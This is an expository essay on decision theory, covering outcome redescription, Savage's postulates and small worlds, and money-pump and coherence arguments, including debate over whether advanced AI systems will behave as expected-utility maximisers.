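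Defenders of expected utility can reply by keeping the axioms and changing the list of outcomes. Someone who turns down a certain 100 million and ends up with nothing may regret it for years, and has more to regret than someone who never had a certain prize available. So they count "nothing, after giving up a sure 100 million" as a separate outcome, with its own utility s.

Suppose the utilities are 0 for getting nothing without regret, 0.9 for 100 million, 1 for 500 million, and s for getting nothing and regretting the choice. In the first choice, the safer option has an expected utility of 0.9 and the riskier one has 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.01s = 0.901 + 0.01s, so the safer option is better if s is below −0.1. In the second choice, the riskier option is better, by 0.1 to 0.099. Allais's choices therefore maximise expected utility if regret lowers utility by more than a tenth of the gap between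 nothing and 500 million.

But the other combinations of choices fit too. Choosing the safer option both times, or the riskier option both times, can be explained without regret. Even the reversed choices fit if 100 million is worth 0.95 and s is 0.5, which makes getting nothing nicer after giving up a fortune. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that on this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on redescription, the theory becomes empty both as a description and as a norm.

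Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote both and add their own objections. The redescription saves the axiom only by making it inapplicable, and it permits Allais's choices without explaining them. It is also selective, because somebody who takes the certain 100 million and then sees ball 7 drawn has missed 500 million and might regret that too.

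They therefore try adding the missing feelings. Regret compares each prize with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. On balls 12 to 100, both options pay the same, so there is nothing to regret. On the first eleven, the two choice problems are identical, so a regretful person picks the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory produces Allais's choices only by assuming a separate draw for each option, and it then violates the axiom.

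Disappointment comes from comparing a prize with what the same option might have paid. In David Bell's theory, it depends on how far the prize falls short of the option's average winnings, which are 139 million for the first riskier option and 50 million for the second. Suppose that a shortfall above 100 million lowers utility by 0.2 and a smaller one has no effect. With the utilities above, the safer option is then better in the first choice, by 0.9 to 0.899, and the riskier one is better in the second, by 0.1 to 0.099. Baccelli and Mongin use a worst-case rule instead of averages, but that rule doesn't produce Allais's second choice, because the riskier option's possible shortfall of 50 million is worse than the safer one's 11 million. Using averages explains both choices, as they wanted, but it makes the value of getting nothing depend on the rest of the lottery, which the independence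 axiom doesn't allow for lotteries over money. They conclude that neither feeling can both explain the choices and save the axiom.

Schwarz would keep the expected utility rule but constrain the utility function. The disappointment calculation can be read either as a new rule for sums of money or as the old rule for outcomes that include disappointment. Mongin and Baccelli call the second approach "utterly unpractical", and Schwarz grants that they may be right. A constraint at least gives the theory content. If giving up a sure prize can never make getting nothing better, then s can't be above 0 and this redescription no longer permits the reversed choices. Many people in Baillon's experiment still made those choices. A defender could add another feeling to accommodate them, but Tversky warned about this kind of freedom.

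Mongin and Baccelli also use compound lotteries to argue against redescription. Suppose the riskier option has two stages. With probability 0.11 you get a ticket that pays 500 million ten times out of eleven and otherwise nothing. With probability 0.89 you get 100 million in the first choice, or nothing in the second. Once you hold the ticket, your prospects are the same in both choices, and Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why losing should hurt more in one than in the other. But the theory treats the two-stage version and the original as the same lottery, so the special regret must be present in both or in neither.

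A person could easily still regret turning down a certain outcome after the first stage. But an experiment by John Conlisk fits Mongin and Baccelli's view. In Blavatskyy and colleagues' data, 44% of his participants made Allais's choices in the basic version, compared with 11% of another group when he presented the problem in three steps.

### The robot that only twitches

If an outcome can include a person's regrets, it can also include the entire history of the universe, a case Rohin Shah considers in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history, we can define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would get less. So a robot that constantly twitches is perfectly maximising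 a utility function, and so is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

Shah explains that this works because the example contains no probabilities. If the policy determines which history occurs, the axioms only require transitive preferences over histories, and an observer can always rank the history the agent chose above the others. His argument is therefore about behaviour. An agent that ranks *lotteries* over histories can still violate independence, unless each history also records which lottery produced it. If histories do record this, completeness requires the agent to rank some very strange lotteries, which give "nothing, after giving up a sure 100 million" to somebody who never had a sure 100 million.

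Shah was responding to the argument that a very intelligent AI system will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and will therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. The twitching robot also looks like an expected utility maximiser but pursues no goals, so the inference fails. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but says this is a fact about the builders and doesn't follow from the axioms. He also expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function usually would pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

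We can conclude more from the theorem if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a given time. Shah replies that snapshots leave out things we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system's utility depends only on them. For instance, a doctor may care whether her patient agreed to the treatment, even if he ends up equally healthy either way.

### Which differences may count?

Amartya Sen gives an example in which describing outcomes coarsely causes a problem even without gambles. A guest offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one. Offered only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. No ranking of slices by size fits both choices, but she may just be polite and never take the largest slice. The theory is therefore wrong about a reasonable person when outcomes are described this coarsely, although describing them very finely makes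 it compatible with even a twitching robot's behavior.

The philosopher John Broome tries to find a position between the two. He counts outcomes as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness makes it rational to prefer the second-largest slice to the largest, so the guest is consistent. Nothing makes it rational to care about twitching on schedule, so Shah's utility function relies on distinctions that don't count.

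If any distinction between outcomes may count, any combination of preferences can be excused by redescribing the outcomes. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits Broome with pointing out that redescription can leave the requirements of rationality empty. To prevent this, we have to say that some preferences are irrational by themselves. What Broome calls a "moderate Humean" denies this, holding that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. Many people would describe decision theory this way, but Broome argues in a 1993 chapter, *Can a Humean be moderate?*, that the position is unstable.

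Baccelli and Mongin think that "rational" is ambiguous here. If a preference only has to cohere with the agent's other preferences, the principle excludes very little. If it has to be defensible in itself, a decision theorist needs an account of what is worth caring about, which the axioms don't contain. They also endorse James Dreier's objection that the guest might have taken the small slice because she was confused. In that case she violated the axioms, even though her choices would have been consistent if politeness had been her reason.

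They prefer to distinguish outcomes only where the agent actually has a preference between them. We could ask the guest whether such a preference exists. Asking helps less with the person facing Allais's choices, because she can tell us that she would have regretted losing, but probably not whether that regret is part of the outcome or part of how she weighs risks. Broome's principle doesn't fully deal with the robot either. An observer who is not allowed to use Shah's utility function can still describe the robot as indifferent between all outcomes, which satisfies all four axioms.

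### The case for the defence

Defenders of the theorem can accept that it takes its outcomes as given but deny that this is a fault. Logic rules out believing both a claim and its negation, and nobody expects it to supply true premises. The axioms can likewise be consistency conditions that apply within whatever model of the world the agent has. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* takes roughly this view. Standard theory assumes that the agent's representation of her problem captures everything relevant to her, and doesn't address whether that representation is legitimate.

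On this reading, an incomplete list doesn't excuse inconsistency. The doctor with the safety rule preferred drug A when every patient took the drug and drug B when half of them never collected it. If those outcomes are all she cares about, her preferences are inconsistent whether or not her list is missing a side effect, and finding the side effect would be a separate improvement.

The other defence is that the agent doesn't need to calculate expected utilities. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* explains that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described *as if* she assigned utilities and maximised their expected value. An experienced doctor's habits might fit the theory even if she has never heard of it. This answers much of MacIver's complaint about impossible computations, provided the agent's choices are close enough to the ideal ones for the purpose at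 hand. MacIver accepts that people tend towards roughly maximising some utility in small, well-understood domains with strong incentives.

Defenders can also answer the charge that the axioms are either false or empty by deciding what counts as part of an outcome before looking at the choices. Before offering somebody Allais's options, we could ask whether she would give up money to avoid the regret of having refused a guaranteed prize. If she would, the outcomes should include regret. If she says she cares only about the money, Allais's choices are inconsistent by her own standards, and she can revise one of them, as Savage did. The theory then rules out some choices, but applying it requires knowing what she cares about independently of the choices being tested.

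The appeal to consistency is the stronger of the two defences. If "as if" only means that some utility function fits the agent's behaviour, the twitching robot meets that standard as easily as the doctor does. Once an agent has settled which outcomes she cares about, consistency gives her a reason to correct conflicts among her preferences, but it gives her no reason to think her list of outcomes is right.

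## Why did Savage assume a complete list of states?

The doctor knew that drug B cures 80% of patients, but people often have to choose without such figures. Someone deciding whether to trust an egg, a business partner or a new drug may have opinions about what will happen but no known odds. Savage's theory covers these cases by deriving both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts. The derivation requires her to have a complete list of states and preferences among far more acts than she could ever perform.

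Savage wrote that a state leaves "no relevant aspect undescribed", so each column of the doctor's table had to specify what both drugs would do.

### Finding out what somebody believes

Savage wanted to infer people's beliefs, like their preferences, from their choices, so he proposed offering them a bet. In his example, a man has taken a brown egg and a white egg out of the icebox. We offer him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good, and we promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one.

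The bet depends on the promise to swap the eggs. If the man had to eat whatever eggs he had, a dollar might be worth more to him on a morning when his breakfast was rotten, and his choice would reflect that difference as well as his beliefs.

A bet like this only shows which of two events he finds more probable. To get a number, we can compare the egg with ten tosses of a coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose he thinks the sequences are all equally likely. He would rather win a prize if the brown egg is rotten than if one of 204 chosen sequences comes up, but with 205 sequences he would rather bet on the coin. So his probability that the egg is rotten lies between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or roughly between 0.199 and 0.200. More tosses narrow the gap, and in the limit only one number fits. Savage's own proof requires only that the man can divide the world into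 events that all seem as improbable to him as we like, so it doesn't need a fair coin.

### Seven postulates and a theorem

Savage's conditions on preferences are as follows, in simplified wording.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | She can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive |
| P2 | If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are |
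| P3 | Learning that an event has happened never changes which of two outcomes she prefers, unless she thought the event virtually impossible |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize |
| P5 | There are two outcomes between which she isn't indifferent |
| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into events so improbable that changing either act's outcome on any one of them leaves her preference as it was |
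| P7 | If she likes an act no better than any of the outcomes another act might give, she likes it no better than that other act; the same holds with "no worse" |

P1 requires preferences among acts to be complete and transitive. Savage considered allowing some acts to be incomparable, but guessed that this would be unproductive. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

P2 comes from what Savage calls the *sure-thing principle*. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage didn't adopt the principle as a postulate, because it refers to knowledge, which his theory has not defined. P2 expresses the idea using only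 preferences among acts.

The doctor's four-state table shows how P2 works. Both drugs cure in state 1 and both harm in state 4, so by P2 those states can't affect her choice between the drugs. Drug A changes nothing in states 2 and 3, while drug B cures in state 2 (probability 0.2) and harms in state 3 (probability 0.1). She therefore only has to choose between leaving a patient as he is and taking a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a cure and a one-third chance of harm. Since her utility for "no change" is 0.7, she leaves him as he is and prescribes drug A. Savage ignored balls 12 to 100 in his reply to Allais for the same reason.

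P3 and P4 separate what a person believes from what she wants. Savage tests P3 on someone who can afford only one of a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic wasn't going to be near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are outcomes, this violates P3. Savage replies that they are acts, and that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a new racket while the friends swim. News about the picnic site changes how likely the swim is, but not how much she would enjoy it. So P3 is partly an instruction to describe outcomes in enough detail that no fact about the world can change how good they are.

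Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy the postulates, there is exactly one probability P for events, and a utility u for outcomes, such that she ranks acts by expected utility. With finitely many states, the expected utility of an act f is

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. The utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The probabilities belong to the person, and somebody else with the same evidence may have different ones.

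P6 makes the probabilities unique, and it can't hold if the list of states is finite. To satisfy P6, the doctor would have to add something like an endless series of coin tosses to her table, although no toss affects her patient. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* argues that Savage's proofs need further problematic assumptions, including one about how rich the collection of events is.

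### Learning from a fixed list

On Savage's account, the doctor needs only one decision to cover everything she might learn. Suppose she can run a test that shows whether drug B would harm her patient. Two possible results and two drugs give four plans, such as "prescribe A if the test is positive, otherwise B". Each plan is itself an act, and she can choose among them before she runs the test.

If the test is positive, only states 3 and 4 remain. Each had probability 0.1, so each now has probability 0.5. More generally, for any events E and F where F has positive probability,

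P(E given F) = P(E and F) / P(F)

This is called *conditioning*. After a positive result, drug A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, and drug B has 0. After a negative result, drug B is certain to cure, so it has an expected utility of 1, and A has 0.925. So the best plan is A after a positive result and B after a negative one, with an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.87. Without the test, her best option had an expected utility of 0.81.

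Savage shows that a decision-maker's best plan always agrees with what she would prefer given each result. When the result comes in, she has nothing left to decide, provided it was on her list of possible results.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes this sequence, in which we elicit probabilities from preferences and then update them on evidence, as the basis of Bayesian computation. Savage also proved that as independent observations accumulate, someone who learns this way is almost certain to become highly confident in the true hypothesis. Suppose the doctor thinks drug B is equally likely to cure 80% or 50% of patients. If 16 of the next 20 patients recover, the odds in favour of 80% rise to about 47 to 1, a probability of 0.98. But Savage's proof assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, that it starts with a positive probability, and that the hypotheses predict different data.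 No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that the doctor has given probability zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't apply at all to one she has never thought of.

*On rereading Savage* repeats the statistician Dennis Lindley's demand that non-Bayesians say which of the axioms they reject. A non-Bayesian could answer that she accepts all seven but doubts that she has the complete set of states to which they apply.

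### Nine states and 19,683 acts

Savage starts with the states and defines acts in terms of them. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, prefers to start with actions and outcomes, because people know what they can do and roughly what might result. He then defines a state as one complete answer to the question of what each action would lead to. With two drugs and three outcomes there are 3² = 9 states. The table shows all nine, with the probabilities from the doctor's four-state table:

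| | B would cure | B would change nothing | B would harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would cure | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A would change nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A would harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Savage's omelette example has more states under this approach. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage used two states, in which the egg is good or rotten. Karni gets four, because the bowl and the saucer might each show the egg to be good or rotten, while throwing it away always leaves a five-egg omelette. In two of the four states, the bowl and the saucer give different results. If inspection is infallible, those two are impossible, leaving Savage's two. Karni likes that the cook now decides whether inspection is infallible, whereas in Savage's version the observer who writes down the states has already decided it.

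Karni also points out that nobody can observe a whole state. A patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins will never find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. A doctor who prescribes drug A and sees a cure knows her patient was in the top row, but not in which cell. If each patient takes only one drug, she can learn only the row and column totals, even from perfect records. But the value of a test can depend on the individual cells, as we saw earlier.

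Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, notes that Savage counts every function from states to outcomes as an act. With nine states and three outcomes, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 acts. Only two of them, prescribing A and prescribing B, are real options. The rest include an act that harms the patient if both drugs would have cured him, and cures him otherwise. Letting acts also depend on one coin toss gives 18 states and more than 387 million acts. Adding "cured but deaf" as a fourth outcome instead gives 16 states and more than 4 billion acts. Savage's axiom P6 requires infinitely many states.

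Savage's theory relies on some of these strange acts. For example, it defines a preference for a cure over harm as a preference for the act that cures in every state over the act that harms in every state. But an act that cures in every state must cure the patient even in the bottom right-hand cell, where both drugs would harm him. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects to making an agent consider things she believes are impossible.

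It is also hard to see how choices could reveal these preferences. Savage reports a method suggested by W. Allen Wallis for a hot man who might want a swim, a shower or a beer. If we offer him all three and he takes the swim, we don't learn whether he preferred the shower to the beer. Wallis would have him rank all three, then draw two at random and give him the one he ranked higher. The method would also work for a list of 19,683 acts, but only if we could deliver any act on the list, and no doctor can deliver a cure to a patient in the bottom right-hand cell.

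In practice, people who use the theory don't rank the acts one at a time. Once the doctor has probabilities for the nine states and a utility for "no change", she can calculate the expected utility of any act. The theorem goes in the opposite order, deriving the probabilities and utilities from the ranking. It therefore gives her a reason to use expected utility only if she already has the full ranking, or is at least willing to accept the postulates as constraints on a ranking she would have to make up.

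Savage's ideal person also has unlimited capacity to think. Savage proposed "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", while admitting that this is far from true in complicated situations. Such a person can't be uncertain about anything that logic alone could settle, so she would know the ten-thousandth digit of π.

### Look before you leap

Savage's cook might wonder what to do if the rotten egg spoils the omelette. Savage answers that the list of acts was too short. Instead of "break into bowl", we should write "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", "break into bowl, and in case of disaster take the family to a restaurant", and so on. If we keep including later choices in the present one, the cook ends up with a single decision about how to live the rest of his life, and with states that describe everything relevant to it. Savage calls this complete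 model the *grand world*. A *small world* is a simplified model for one decision. It ignores some of the distinctions between grand-world states, so each small-world state is a set of grand-world states.

Savage compares the two approaches to the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes Savage to mean that his theory applies only in small worlds, and reports that he called using it anywhere else "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which you can always look before you leap.

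Savage calls it "utterly ridiculous" to decide now on one policy for your whole life, down to the smallest detail, because no human being can do anything like that. He calls the look-before-you-leap principle "preposterous" "if carried to extremes". In the same sentence, he says the principle is still the proper subject of his book, because crossing bridges when you come to them means confining your attention to a world small enough that you can look before you leap within it.

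On another reading, Savage was mocking a superhuman task, not restricting his theory, so the grand world remains the ideal case and people use small worlds to approximate it. Other remarks of his support this reading. He says that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and that the idea of one overall decision had guided his whole argument. Savage's son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), similarly describes his father as looking for a formal approach to planning ahead "under idealized circumstances".

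The second reading fits the quoted words better, since Savage applied them to the extreme version of the principle. But Binmore is right about the practical conclusion, because Savage says his theory can claim to be realistic only if isolated decisions resemble the grand one in miniature. Savage also thought that even small worlds were often too large, because people can't plan a picnic or play chess by looking before they leap, however narrowly they limit the states and acts. Binmore, by contrast, counts games as small worlds almost by definition. Savage seems to be concerned with limited computing power, and Binmore with possibilities missing from the list. The rules of chess determine every possible position, so a player with enough computing power could consider them all, but more computing power wouldn't help somebody whose list of possibilities has a gap.

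Binmore also has an argument that doesn't depend on how we read Savage. He asks why anyone should want to be consistent, given that physicists use quantum theory and relativity although the two conflict where they overlap. His answer is that consistency helps people to test their gut feelings. Somebody, whom he calls Alice, imagines everything she might learn, works out what she would then believe, and revises her judgements until they fit together. After this process, she has no reason to depart from conditioning when she learns something. But if there was too much to imagine, she will have thought carefully about the likely events and hardly at all about the unlikely ones. When one of the unlikely ones happens, Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to think again, and her new conclusions may not be the ones that conditioning gives. He cites the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as an example.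 (He also asks how to extend the theory to some larger worlds.)

Savage can accept all of this, because he assumed that thinking takes no time or effort. But the argument counts against people who regard conditioning as the only rational way to learn, a view that Binmore says is widespread among economists.

### When does a small world give the right answer?

Nobody works with the grand world, so it matters whether a small world leads to the same choices. Savage's example is a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The convertible is fragile, and is worth having only if Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm. If somebody in his family falls ill, he will want the cash, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad to have bought a car. So what a small world treats as a certain outcome, such as owning the convertible, is really an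 act with uncertain results. Savage doubted whether anything in real life comes close to being an outcome in the strict sense.

Let V(k) be the average value of a small-world outcome k, such as owning the convertible, and let V(k given S) be its value if the small-world state S holds. Suppose an act gives outcome k₁ in state S₁, k₂ in state S₂, and so on. The small-world model and the grand-world model then score it as follows:

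Small-world score = P(S₁)V(k₁) + P(S₂)V(k₂) + …

Grand-world score = P(S₁)V(k₁ given S₁) + P(S₂)V(k₂ given S₂) + …

The scores agree for every act if the value of each outcome doesn't depend on which small-world state holds, so that V(k given S) always equals V(k).

This can fail. Suppose the convertible is worth 10 to Jones if the summer is dry and 2 if it rains, each with probability 0.5, and having no car is worth 5 either way. Jones writes the convertible's average value, 6, in his table. Somebody then offers him the convertible if it rains and no car if it is dry.

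| | If it rains | If it is dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal, small world | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| The deal, grand world | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| No car | 5 | 5 | 5 |

He accepts the deal in the small world because 5.5 is more than 5, but he should refuse it in the grand world. He mistakenly used the convertible's average value in a column where it is always raining.

Savage's exact condition is slightly weaker, because it requires only the differences in value between outcomes to stay the same. Suppose having no car is worth 6 if it is dry and 4 if it rains, and having the convertible is worth 7 and 5. The averages are still 5 and 6, but the deal now scores 5.5 in both models because rain lowers both values by the same amount.

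Jones can catch the original mistake because his preferences violate P3. On average he prefers the convertible to no car, but if he learned that it was going to rain he would prefer no car. A more troublesome kind of small world satisfies all the postulates and still gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose that a car is worth 9 to Jones in dry weather and 3 in rain, and having no car is worth 0. He now prefers the car in either weather, so P3 holds. He gives rain a probability of 0.5, so the car is worth 6 to him on average, and a deal that gives him the car only if it rains is worth 1.5. He therefore values that deal the same as a lottery ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning the car. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he gives rain a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

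These bets have the same problem that the man with the eggs would have had without the promise of replacements. Savage's method separates belief from desire only if the prize is worth the same in every state. If Jones himself multiplies his real probability of 0.5 by the average value of 6, he gets 3 for both deals, although one is worth three times as much to him as the other.

Savage thought there was little risk of being misled by such a small world. But he admitted that his condition seems impossible to check "without taking the grand world much too seriously". His best example of a safe case is a lottery in which somebody draws numbered tickets from a drum. The number drawn doesn't affect how useful a prize such as a car would be, so each prize has the same value whatever the draw.

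The philosopher James Joyce later proposed a version of expected utility theory that avoids Jones's mistake. According to the encyclopedia article *Savage, Leonard James*, an option's expected utility in Joyce's version is the same however we divide up the states. In effect, Jones has to write 2 in the rain column, which is the value of a convertible *given rain*. That corrects the arithmetic, but Jones still has to realise that the weather affects how much he will enjoy the car.

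### Small worlds as constructions

Savage judged small worlds by comparing them, "tongue in cheek", with the grand world, and he may not have believed that a grand world existed. *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) quotes a letter in which Savage told Aumann that an ultimate analysis of outcomes "probably … does not exist and certainly threatens to be cumbersome".

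Modica therefore drops the comparison and studies the small world as it looks to the person using it, who suspects that she has left something out. In standard theory, an act that leads to a cure in every listed state is as good as a cure. In Modica's model, an act that leads to the same outcome in every listed state is worth less than that outcome if the outcome is good, and more if it is bad, as though something unlisted might push the result towards a neutral point. A number between 0 and 1 measures how far she trusts her model. Suppose the doctor's trust is 0.9, and the neutral point is "no change", at 0.7. An act that cures in every listed state is then worth 0.97 to her instead of 1, and an act that harms in every listed state is worth 0.07 instead of 0.

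This is a sensible way to represent doubt about a list, but it doesn't help her choose between drugs. Modica leaves her preferences among acts to existing theories and changes only how acts compare with outcomes that are certain. If she ranked drug A above drug B before, she still does, because a general suspicion that something is missing is no reason to think worse of one drug than the other.

Shafer goes further and argues that people construct small worlds instead of finding them. On his view, the doctor creates her list of states and her preferences as she analyses the problem. An expected utility analysis is then only an argument that compares her problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better.

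Savage's condition suggests one way to judge the comparison. In a game of chance, the draw decides who gets which prize but doesn't affect what the prizes are worth. But in Jones's choice between the cars, the rain that decides whether he gets the convertible also decides whether he will enjoy it. He can discover this without describing the grand world, by asking whether he would still want the convertible if he knew it was going to rain. He can ask this only because rain is already on his list of states.

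## Does an agent that breaks the axioms lose out?

Savage used his postulates to check his own decisions, and someone who doesn't care about consistency can ignore them. Some writers on artificial intelligence think capable agents will end up obeying the axioms anyway. Steve Omohundro gave the argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows. If an agent violates the axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI systems competent, and a competent agent avoids such losses. So advanced AI systems will obey the axioms and behave as if they maximised expected utility.

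### How to take money from a doctor

The doctor who ignored small differences in the risk of harm preferred drug C to A, B to C, and A to B. Suppose she has one course of drug A in her cupboard, and would pay at least a dollar to swap any drug for one she prefers. A salesman charges her a dollar to swap A for C, another dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has the drug she started with and $3 less, and ten rounds of this would cost her $30.

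If she knew which trades would be offered, she would stop at C, because taking B would lead her to swap again for A, which she likes less than C. She would have paid one dollar for a drug she prefers, which is no loss.

But a cleverer salesman can take money even from a doctor who looks ahead. She has none of the drugs, and he offers her A for a dollar. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she refuses that too, she can choose between A and C for free. She reasons backwards. She would choose C over A, so refusing B means getting C, and she prefers B to C. She is therefore choosing now between A for a dollar and B for free, and she prefers A even at that price. She pays a dollar for a drug she could have had for free.

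The doctor with the safety rule, who violated independence, also loses money. She never prescribes a drug with more than a 10% risk of harm, and otherwise chooses the one most likely to cure the patient. She has prescribed drug A, which the patient has an even chance of collecting. Drug B is more likely to cure him, and its risk of harm is only 10% at this stage because he may never collect it, so she pays a dollar to change the prescription to B. If he turns up, B's risk is 20%, and she pays another dollar to change back to A. If he doesn't, she has spent a dollar for nothing. Either way, she would have done better to keep A, although she too could avoid the loss by looking ahead.

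Incomplete preferences lead to a different kind of pump. Another doctor put the utility of "no change" somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and couldn't compare drug B with either version of drug A. Suppose she has the improved A. The salesman offers her B in exchange, and she accepts because she doesn't think B is worse. He then offers her the original A in exchange for B. She doesn't think the original A is worse than B, so she accepts again and ends up with a slightly worse version of the drug she started with.

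The doctor with cyclic preferences wanted to make every trade, but this doctor just didn't object to them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) calls a pump *forcing* if the agent's preferences require it to make each trade, and *non-forcing* if they only permit it to.

### What do the theorems prove?

People who argue that advanced AI will maximise expected utility often cite "coherence theorems". In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) claims that no theorem shows that every agent who can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a *dominated strategy*. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem identify which preferences have an expected utility representation, and neither is about trades or losses.

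Guaranteed losses do appear in *Dutch book* arguments, which concern beliefs. Suppose somebody assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. This is a reason for her probabilities to add up to one, but it has no bearing on whether she must be able to compare drug A with drug B.

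The complete class theorem comes closer to showing that an agent that breaks the axioms loses out. According to the theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the possible circumstances. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. It also assumes a list of the possible circumstances.

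The case for completeness therefore depends on the pump, which Thornley thinks an agent can easily escape. The doctor can do so by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She can still swap the improved A for B, but then she refuses the original A, because she has given up the improved A, which she likes more. She isn't acting against her preferences, since she never preferred the original A to B.

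The policy never makes her choose something she likes less than another available option, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can keep drug X, or give it up and then choose between Y and Z. If she gives up X, the policy rules out Y if she likes it less than X. That would be a problem only if she also liked Z less than Y. By transitivity, she would then like Z less than X as well. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X, so she would have kept X.

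Without completeness, the arguments for the other axioms are weaker too. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the most careful versions, and those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. Somebody who prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A with C, violates transitivity without having a cycle of preferences that a salesman could exploit.

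### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales, in the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Studies*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences works when the aim is to predict how AI systems will behave, but he rejects the overall argument.

Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. The doctor who accepts no risk of harm for any chance of a cure is such an agent. She will pay a penny to remove a risk of harm, whether the risk is 10%, one in a billion, or smaller still. This seems extravagant, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, since each penny removes a risk she cares about. Bales, who takes this argument from Gustafsson, calls such spending quasi-exploitation and sees no good reason to expect AI systems to avoid it. For example, a system designed to reduce suffering might pay a fixed price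 to avoid any chance of infinite suffering.

He also doubts that competition removes every exploitable preference. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each of them has a consistent ranking, but the board's preferences form a cycle. Boards like this survive in competitive markets, presumably because the flaw does them little harm or because voting has other benefits. A forum essay, *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, suggests that a whole economy may violate independence and still become more capable. People who care a lot about some event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it doesn't happen. The possibility of the event thus changes the economy's preferences about outcomes where it doesn't happen. The essay calls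 this only a "maybe-example", because its author doesn't know of a mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from invaders and thieves.

Bales also argues that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. It helps only if somebody knows about the flaw in an agent's preferences, wants to use it and has the right goods to trade. People usually exploit each other through fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against these.

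Making a system immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. The work of making its preferences consistent could instead go into improving its understanding of finance, which might save it more money. Calculating expected utilities over a very detailed list of states takes an impractical amount of computation, while a coarse list takes less but leaves out detail. A system with cyclic preferences might also have reason not to fix them in a successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor differs only in preferring A to C, then the successor will pay to swap C for A. The original system would see this as paying to make things worse.

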